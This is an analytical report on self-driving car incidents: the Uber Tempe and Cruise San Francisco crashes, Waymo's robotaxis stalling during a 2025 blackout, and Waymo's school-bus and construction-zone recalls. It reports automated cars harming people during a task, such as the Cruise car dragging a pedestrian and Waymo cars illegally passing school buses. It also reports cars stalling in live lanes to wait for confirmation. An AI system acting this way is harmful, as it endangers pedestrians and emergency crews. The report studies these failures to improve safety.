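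Many developers of automated cars have made a person the fallback, either in the driver's seat or at a remote centre. That person, too, has to take over while there is still time to recover. A car at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres in the 2.5 seconds that a distracted driver might need to look up and start braking.

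## Two crashes in which the car misread what was happening: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a person in the driver's seat ready to take over. In 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Each car had detected the woman seconds before hitting her, and investigators found no failed sensor or computer in either car.

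### Tempe, second by second

The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the Tempe crash from the car's records. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with lidar, radar and cameras. The woman it hit was crossing a lit road at night, where there was no crosswalk.

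| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
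| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software never labelled her a pedestrian, but the wrong labels did harm mainly because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Software needs at least two past positions to predict where something is going. If a person is 0.7 metres further across the road than half a second ago, they are walking at 1.4 metres per second, and the software can project their path from that. With only one position left after a label change, Uber's software treated the woman as stationary.

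When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software combined that history with a typical goal for the type of object. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually travel along it, so the software predicted that she would too. It assigned pedestrians no such goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

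The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than Uber's limits allowed. Uber capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second squared each second. In such an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not signal that the delay had begun.

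After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each limit mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the point of collision. If it had started braking then, within its limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up to full permitted force. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. To stop in time under the original limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. By then the software had labelled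 her a bicycle, and that label would have been good enough if the software had also detected that the bicycle was moving sideways.

### What Uber had designed and what the car had learned

Engineers train the part of such a system that recognises objects, so the changing labels look like a learned error. The other causes were ordinary design decisions. Uber had chosen to discard the history, hold back the braking and leave out the possibility of a pedestrian crossing between junctions. It left out that possibility even though its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators routinely met jaywalkers and were trained for such encounters.

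Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, the standard car also avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed a lot before hitting it. The Volvo system could have served as a simple fallback like the one engineers tried to build for the taxiing aircraft.

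That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and up one second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

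The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor management of the risk as a contributing one. That order is debatable, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it gets more reliable. The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had made the operator's attention its main safeguard, then removed most of what might have maintained it. In the autumn of 2017 it went from two people in each car to one, and it seldom checked the footage from the cameras that recorded the operators.

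### San Francisco, before the first stop

Cruise's cars had nobody in the driver's seat. After the crash of 2 October 2023, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports with some technical details blacked out. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) and drew safety lessons, which were outside the scope of both reports.

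At 9:29 that evening, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a green light. A woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The robotaxi's learned model correctly predicted that she would leave its lane before it arrived, so the car kept accelerating, from 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she crossed in front of it. Koopman argues that accelerating was still a mistake, and probably against California's road rules, because it left the car less time to react if anything changed.

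Oncoming traffic then blocked the woman's way, and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The robotaxi was tracking both her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its planning software only checked whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way. It could not check whether they might hit each other, so the car did not slow down.

The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. When she landed, the robotaxi was about 6.5 metres from the point where it hit her. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have narrowly avoided her by braking at that moment. It sent the brake command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. If the robotaxi had still been doing 13.5 mph when she landed, it would have needed only a little over half the braking distance.

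### Why the car moved again

The robotaxi's sensors correctly registered that it had hit something. What it did next depended on which side of the car had been struck:

1. The software looked up where it had last tracked the object. The lidars could see only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, and the track put her beside the car.
2. It therefore recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side impact the car was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane.
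3. The car was already in that lane. Its map had the edge of the lane labelled wrongly, however, so the software did not accept the place where the car had stopped and looked for another.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again 0.05 seconds later. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres). Her body held the car back and made a wheel spin. The software treated the mismatch between the wheels as a fault in the car and stopped it, with a rear tyre on her legs. Without that response, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet (30 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

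Cruise intended the manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state away from traffic. Koopman suggests that Cruise may also have been responding to months of public complaints about robotaxis blocking the road.

### A car with no record of what it had done

In the San Francisco crash, the robotaxi failed to recognize the consequences of the collision. It had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute, and one of its cameras had recorded the Nissan hitting her. It had also registered its own impact, and its software treated anything it hit other than a vehicle as a possible person. The anti-lock brakes had reacted as a front wheel went over her. From the impact until the car's final stop, a side camera showed her feet and lower legs, which the software briefly detected but never identified.

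Any attentive person with half of this information would have suspected that someone was under the car, but the robotaxi had no program to combine the information and draw that inference. When tracking lost the woman, she dropped out of the data used for the next decision. Koopman says the car in effect forgot her.

Without improving a car's perception, engineers could program it to keep a list of the people it was tracking within a few metres before an impact, and to stay still until its sensors had found each of them at a safe distance. This would sometimes strand a car because a bystander had walked behind a van, but the rule would apply only after an impact, when a delay is easy to justify.

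Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, proposes the even simpler safeguard of waiting for a human to confirm before moving. Cruise already had remote staff in Arizona, and the car contacted them automatically but moved off without waiting for their help. They connected within about five seconds of the impact. One remembered seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

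### The company did much the same

Contractors were the first to learn of the dragging. Remote staff saw part of it, and a support worker at the scene photographed a trail of blood that ended at the car. Cruise's incident team classed the crash as minor for the first two hours. A bystander called the emergency services, but no one from Cruise seems to have done so.

Executives spent the night trying to correct news stories that left out the Nissan. The correction was fair, but it became the company's account of the whole event, and they did not revise it when they learned more. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer reported in the company's chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 people attended the 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed. But the communications team kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped completely immediately after hitting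 her, and showed them a video that ended before the car dragged her.

Cruise planned to play the full video in its meetings with regulators and answer questions. Internet problems disrupted three of these meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in those three, although it was described as the "biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials did see the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise, but they had no power over its permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had that power and suspended the permits on 24 October.

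Engineers had asked the day after the crash whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The company, like its car, carried on after a serious injury based on an early and incomplete account of what had happened. The company's decision is harder to excuse, because its executives had the facts by breakfast and the car never did.

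Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. Cruise paid for the firm's investigation, and the firm did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

In *Cruise report*, a set of notes on the Quinn Emanuel findings, Luu argues that the conduct they condemn is normal in technology companies, and probably more open than that of most large ones. If so, the problem is harder to fix than a few bad decisions by executives who have since left. A software company can often leave an unflattering fact to its communications department, but a regulator deciding whether cars should stay on the road needs that fact the same day.

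### Leveson's theory of accidents

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a theory of accidents that applies to both the cars and the companies. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that engineers have traditionally explained accidents as chains of events that start with a broken part or a human error. This approach worked well for simpler machines. In a system with a lot of software, interactions between parts can cause an accident even when every part does what its designers specified. The loss of Mars Polar Lander is one of her examples.

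Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller may be a program, a driver, a manager or a regulator. It gives commands, receives feedback, and relies on a model of what it controls. Accidents happen when the commands fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because the controller's model no longer matches reality.

Both crashes fit this description closely. Uber's software modelled the woman as standing still or travelling along the next lane. The engineers who held back the braking assumed that the operator was watching the road, and Uber's managers rarely collected the feedback that would have corrected that assumption. Cruise's software modelled the collision as something touching the side of the car. Replacing a broken part would not have corrected any of these errors.

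Her method for finding such problems in advance is called STPA, for system-theoretic process analysis. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the controllers and the commands and feedback that connect them. For each command, they ask in what circumstances it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they look for reasons the controller might act in one of these ways anyway.

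Here is what that questioning might produce for the command "pull over after a collision":

| The command is | Dangerous when | A requirement that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Given | A person is under the car or caught on it | Stay still until everyone near the impact has been located |
| Withheld | The car has stopped on a railway crossing or beside a fire | Let remote staff order the car to move |
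| Given too early | Nobody has yet looked at the scene | Wait for remote staff to confirm |
| Continued too long | Something is holding the car back | After an impact, treat unexpected resistance as a possible trapped person |

The last step, asking why the car might pull over with a person underneath, matters most here. One possible reason is that the car has misidentified which side was hit. An analyst who wrote that down would then have asked how the software determines the side of impact. The second row shows that "never move" is not a safe rule either.

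### Could anyone have named the hazard beforehand?

Cruise staff called the sequence that put the woman in front of their car "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that pedestrians thrown into another lane are quite foreseeable. An analyst using STPA can identify the danger of dragging without settling that disagreement, because the method works backwards from the harm. The analyst only has to imagine the car moving with someone under it and doesn't need to foresee the collision with the Nissan.

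Cruise seems to have recognised the danger of driving on after hitting someone, because its software ordered an emergency stop after a frontal impact with anything that might be a person. But the design did not allow for the software being wrong about where the impact was. It is not publicly known whether Cruise had considered that risk and accepted it, or had never listed it.

The table deserves some scepticism, because filling it in is easy after the crash has happened. A full analysis of a robotaxi would produce a very large number of such rows, and STPA does not attach probabilities to them, so engineers still have to decide which ones to work on. They can decide badly, and naming a hazard only helps if somebody then changes the design. A team had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure before Mars Polar Lander was lost, and Uber was training its operators to watch for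 jaywalkers while its software made no allowance for them.

### Would a more accurate network have been enough?

Better accuracy alone might well have been enough to prevent the Tempe crash. If the network had labelled the woman a pedestrian early and kept that label, the software would have kept her tracking history and could have predicted her path. Uber's simulation offers some support for this. With software from September 2018, the simulated system recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had by then changed several things, including the rule about discarding tracking history, so the simulation doesn't show what accuracy alone would have achieved.

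That rule also required far more accuracy from the network than necessary. Suppose the software needs ten consistent labels in a row to predict a path. If each label is right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, the network gets ten right in a row only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent accuracy, it still fails about one time in ten. These numbers are made up, and real errors tend to cluster. Keeping the object's history when its label changes takes almost no extra work and removes most of this problem.

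In San Francisco, better labels would have made no difference to the dragging. Exponent points out that the software responded to a collision with an unknown object exactly as it would to a collision with a pedestrian. Tracking the woman's position more accurately would have helped, because the software would then have recorded a frontal impact and kept the car stopped. But following a tumbling person at very close range, largely hidden from the lidars by the car itself, is among the hardest perception tasks. A correct map would apparently also have been enough to prevent the dragging, as would a rule to wait a few seconds for the remote staff.

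Better prediction would not have helped before the impact either, unless somebody had also changed the planning software to use it, because the car already had information showing that the Nissan and the woman were on course to collide.

Leveson's argument therefore holds, with the qualification that errors in perception were necessary causes of both crashes. But in each case engineers had several cheaper and more dependable ways to interrupt the sequence of events, most of them outside the network.

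### The comparison with human drivers

Defenders of automated cars reply that attentive people misjudge such events too. The strongest evidence is the Nissan's driver, who hit a woman standing in the road without braking and then fled. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable driver in the robotaxi's place would probably not have avoided her. At night people typically take two to three seconds to respond to something unexpected, and the robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

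That conclusion looks right for most drivers but not for the quickest. The robotaxi covered about 23 metres in those 2.9 seconds. A driver who started braking after two seconds would have travelled about 16 metres before braking and roughly another 5 to 7 while stopping, and so might have stopped just short of her. Exponent accepts that some drivers would have reacted to the Nissan's impact and others would not. Koopman argues that it is inconsistent for developers to advertise their cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people, then judge them against an average human when they do badly.

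Neither point matters for the dragging that followed. Exponent itself found that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. The comparison with a human driver therefore excuses Cruise for much of the first impact but not for the dragging. It excuses Uber less, since an attentive driver would probably have had time to act.

### What became of the two programmes

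Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a chime sounded if a camera detected the person in the driver's seat looking away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalkers, and braked in an emergency even if braking could only soften the impact. Uber had also moved its radars to another frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which suggests that the conflict had been solvable all along. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in a deal announced in December 2020. Prosecutors did not charge the company over the death. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

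Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change their collision software so that a car would stay stopped after an impact like this one. Its chief executive resigned, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Cruise had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

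A car that stays where it is after a collision needs someone to respond, and it may block the road until they do. Cruise's remote staff reached this car within seconds, but they were not dealing with problems across the whole fleet that evening.

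## Robotaxis stalled by a power cut: San Francisco, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic signals went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Some had sent queries to Waymo's staff and were waiting for replies.

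### The evening of the blackout

The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, according to the utility's account in Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo's cars coped well at first. They treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later.

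In some cases, though, a car first asks remote assistance staff to confirm that it can cross, then waits for a reply. In a filing to California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) explained that replies usually come promptly, but that at about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their normal volume. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

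By then the cars were getting in the way of emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes an ambulance that met a stopped Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters heading for the substation had to move another Waymo, and a third blocked a crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

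The city counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because city staff had more urgent work than writing reports. However, SFMTA accepts that nobody can cleanly separate the trouble caused by the cars from that caused by the blackout, and most of that day's emergency calls had nothing to do with the cars.

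Waymo's figures are larger. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to fetch the car. Waymo points out that the total includes ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates the problem at dark signals. The total amounts to no more than about 23 long stops for every 100 dark signals crossed.

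Waymo had an incomplete picture of its fleet's effect on the city. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) recounts that the company's co-chief executive texted the mayor at 8:24 p.m. that all the locations he had listed were clear and had been since before 7 p.m. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but the city's records show at least four. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in early January the company refused to tell the regulator how many stops there had been. Waymo published the number three weeks later.

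### How a queue of cars grows

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer requests from the cars, whose software can use or reject the answers, but they don't steer. Only a specialist team based in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). If staffing was the same in December, each agent would have had about 12 of the 829 cars to look after, even if every agent on duty had been working on San Francisco.

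An example with made-up numbers shows what happens when requests for help come in faster than staff can answer them. Suppose 10 agents serve 400 cars driving in one part of a city. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so together the agents can give 20 answers a minute. On a normal day, a car asks for help once every 50 minutes. That makes 8 requests a minute, and almost no car has to wait.

Then the signals fail, and each moving car asks once every 10 minutes. At first the agents receive 40 requests a minute and answer 20, so the number of stopped cars grows by 20 a minute. The growth slows down because a stopped car sends no new requests. If B cars are stopped, their number changes each minute by

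(400 − B)/10 − 20.

| Minutes after the signals fail | Cars stopped | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 126 | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 173 | 9 minutes |
| 60 | 200 | 10 minutes |

After an hour, half the fleet is stopped, although the agents are working as fast as before. If the jammed junctions are harder to interpret, so that each answer takes 45 seconds, the number of stopped cars rises to 267 and the wait doubles to 20 minutes.

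Stopped cars also blocked one another, a cause of the real jam that the example leaves out. A resident quoted by Fortune saw five Waymos crowding a single junction. If an agent answers the second car in a line, that car still can't move until the first one does.

This is emergent behaviour in the sense used so far. It is sensible for a car to check with staff before it crosses a junction with no working lights, and an engineer who tested one car in a small outage would have seen it send a query, get an answer and drive on. The jam appears only when many cars send queries to the same few people. Like the traffic jam in Rushby's argument, it follows from the model once somebody adds the missing fact, in this case the size of the staff.

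There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called the hotline five times that day and spent 38 minutes on the phone, but Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The fleet then became too large for this arrangement. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, called the result an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

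### Hundreds of copies meet the same surprise

Human drivers got stuck in the blackout too, and police had to direct traffic by hand. But each driver decides separately how to cross a dark junction. Waymo's cars share their software, so a scene that makes one car stop and request help will probably do the same to the next. Their need for help is correlated, like the failures of the camera network and its monitor in heavy rain, but across hundreds of copies of the same software.

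Average demand is a bad basis for staffing when cars' needs for help are correlated. Suppose (with made-up numbers again) that each of 800 cars needs help 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average 8 cars need help at once, and the number exceeds 20 less than one time in a thousand, so 20 agents seem to be enough. Now suppose there is also a blackout on one day in a thousand, when each car needs help 30 percent of the time. About 240 cars then need help at once. But the blackout raises the average over the thousand days only from 1 percent to 1.03 percent, so a manager who relied on the average would see no reason to hire more agents.

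Keeping 240 agents on duty would fix this, but nearly all of them would have nothing to do on the other 999 days. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor who led a hearing on the blackout in March 2026, wanted Waymo to be able to bring in a much larger workforce in emergencies. That helps only if the extra people can start within minutes, because nearly two-thirds of the backlog in the example builds up in the first ten minutes. The city has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size. A company can also take cars off the road early or reduce the help they need.

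### Does waiting in a traffic lane count as safe?

Engineers grade automated driving by the SAE J3016 standard. A level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when it can't continue, while a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith objects that the standard sets no minimum requirements for that condition. He says that if a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at level 3, because at that moment it depends on a person to get it out of the way.

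Waymo can point out that its staff only give advice and that nearly all the cars eventually drove on by themselves. Moving is also not always safer than staying put, as when the Cruise car tried to pull over with a woman underneath it. A careful driver would also hesitate for a few seconds at a dark junction. But Smith's objection gets stronger the longer the car waits. After several minutes, the car is an obstacle, and how soon it moves depends on how busy an office in Arizona or the Philippines is.

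The missing minimum requirement could be a time limit. California already counts a stop of 120 seconds as a stoppage if the car needs outside help to continue, and a rule could require the car to clear the junction and park by then. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that cites a letter from Waymo on this point, several companies often design their cars to do something similar, typically by pulling over, if the cars cannot reach staff in time. If Waymo's cars had such a rule in December, it did not clear the way for the ambulance. But a car at the front of a queue may have to cross the junction to park, and crossing is what it was requesting help with.

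Smith also wants companies to plan for lost communications. In the first days, he and others suspected that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks and cut the cars off from their staff, though he marked this as speculation. Waymo has since blamed the number of requests, which is consistent with so many of the cars continuing to drive. But a larger disaster could well cut the connection. If no requests were answered, 253 of the example's 400 cars would be stopped after ten minutes and 380 after half an hour, and extra staff would make no difference. A fallback for this case has to work entirely on board, like the simple controllers that stop a taxiing aircraft.

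A third criticism is that the industry treats each car as independent. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing them would have required releasing particular cars first. A system that handles requests in order of arrival can't do this, and Smith suspects that poor sorting can make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would explain. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems, which may help. But according to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or its ratio of remote staff to cars.

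### Crossing "more decisively"

Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" and told the regulator that it raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, disagreed in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025): "This is not an edge case. California loses power all the time." Cummings is right that power cuts are common. The scale of this one was unusual, but a company with hundreds of cars in an earthquake zone could have planned for it.

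Waymo has since changed its system so that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert, letting staff respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, and cars there then cross dark junctions "more decisively". Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

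This should greatly reduce the backlog. If each car in the example sent a request every 25 minutes instead of every 10, the agents would receive 16 requests a minute, fewer than the 20 they can answer, and the queue would almost disappear without hiring more agents. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had argued for this kind of remedy, saying the jams could have cleared if the cars could have acted without the extra check.

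The drawback is that nobody catches the car's mistakes at those junctions. The car might take a working signal for a dark one, perhaps because the sun is behind it. Suppose the network recognises 99 percent of dark signals and wrongly reports 1 working signal in 1,000 as dark (these rates are made up too). On a normal day, when perhaps 1 signal in 1,000 is dark, about half of those it reports as dark are working, so a human check is well worth a short wait. In a blackout that has put out half the signals, only about 1 in 1,000 of its reports of a dark signal is wrong, and the check adds little. Marking the region therefore gives the car information that partly justifies acting on those reports without a check.

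The benefit depends on the mark being accurate. Power usually comes back district by district. If the mark is still in place when only 1 signal in 100 is dark, about 1 in 11 of the signals the network reports as dark will be working, and a car that no longer requests confirmation might cross on red. The mark also does not show whether the other drivers at a dark junction will take turns.

Any such error would also affect cars across the region at once, because they would all be following the same instruction. A fleet that waits too long causes jams that people can see and clear, but the first sign that a fleet is moving too readily may be a collision. Human checks can also fail. The Markey report describes a Waymo that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information.

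To judge the trade-off, an outsider would need to know how often agents had told a car not to cross. If they nearly always approved the crossing, Waymo has given up very little. But Waymo has not published that figure, and all seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to disclose even how often their cars need help. Cummings concluded in Insurance Journal that authorities need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operation.

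### What happened in 2026

No blackout on the same scale seems to have tested the change since. The closest case was in Atlanta in April 2026, when three Waymos stopped side by side at a broken signal that was flashing red and blocked every lane in one direction, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo brings traffic to a standstill in major American city*. A driver should treat a flashing red light like a stop sign and go when the way is clear. The cars run the same software, so their stopping together was not a coincidence, though their arriving together may have been. Only one signal was faulty and the city had power, so a system for marking blackout regions would probably not have helped.

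On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after the fireworks trapped dozens of Waymos in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that some ran out of power and needed towing. As in the December power cut, many cars met the same adverse conditions at once, and people had to come out to retrieve them.

During a storm on 18 November, water from manholes flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco, and a Waymo stopped in front of the water in one of the few lanes still open, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Stopping short of floodwater is good driving, but here it made the traffic jam worse. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day, according to *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026).

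Five days later, with more storms forecast for Thanksgiving, Waymo announced in advance that it would pause service, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). This was a clear improvement on December 2025, when the company kept taking passengers for hours after the lights went out. Suspending the whole service to avoid blocking the streets is reasonable when a forecast allows time to bring the cars in. But an earthquake would come without warning, and the cars already on the road would have to get out of the way with whatever staff and phone signal were left.

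## School buses and closed lanes: Waymo's repeated recalls

Waymo filed at least five safety recalls with the federal regulator NHTSA between December 2025 and November 2026. Waymo owns the fleet and usually fixes the fault with a software update, so nobody has to bring a car in. But cars kept passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after updates that were supposed to prevent both.

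### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in the recall notice it filed with NHTSA on 10 December, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software has features that keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way. The features predated the release and had not caused this before.

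Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Because the fleet was then covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 such incidents. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked whether the company would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted.

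According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo had announced the update. Those five are weak evidence against the update, because cars were still receiving it until 17 November. The incident on 1 December, reported in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*, is better evidence because every car had the update by then.

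An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

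On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the software update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed and is keeping the total count of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

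"Most" is hard to interpret without the dates of the incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for about 9 weeks, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between the end of the update and the query. If there were 100 incidents, 40 before the fix and 60 after (made-up figures), and the 60 were spread evenly, the rate fell from 4.4 a week to 1.7, and the fix helped a lot. But if Waymo's cars really stopped passing buses in March, all 60 happened in the first 12 to 15 school weeks, at four or five a week. In that case the November update achieved almost nothing, and some later change was responsible for the improvement.

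### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions in spring 2026 when Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane.

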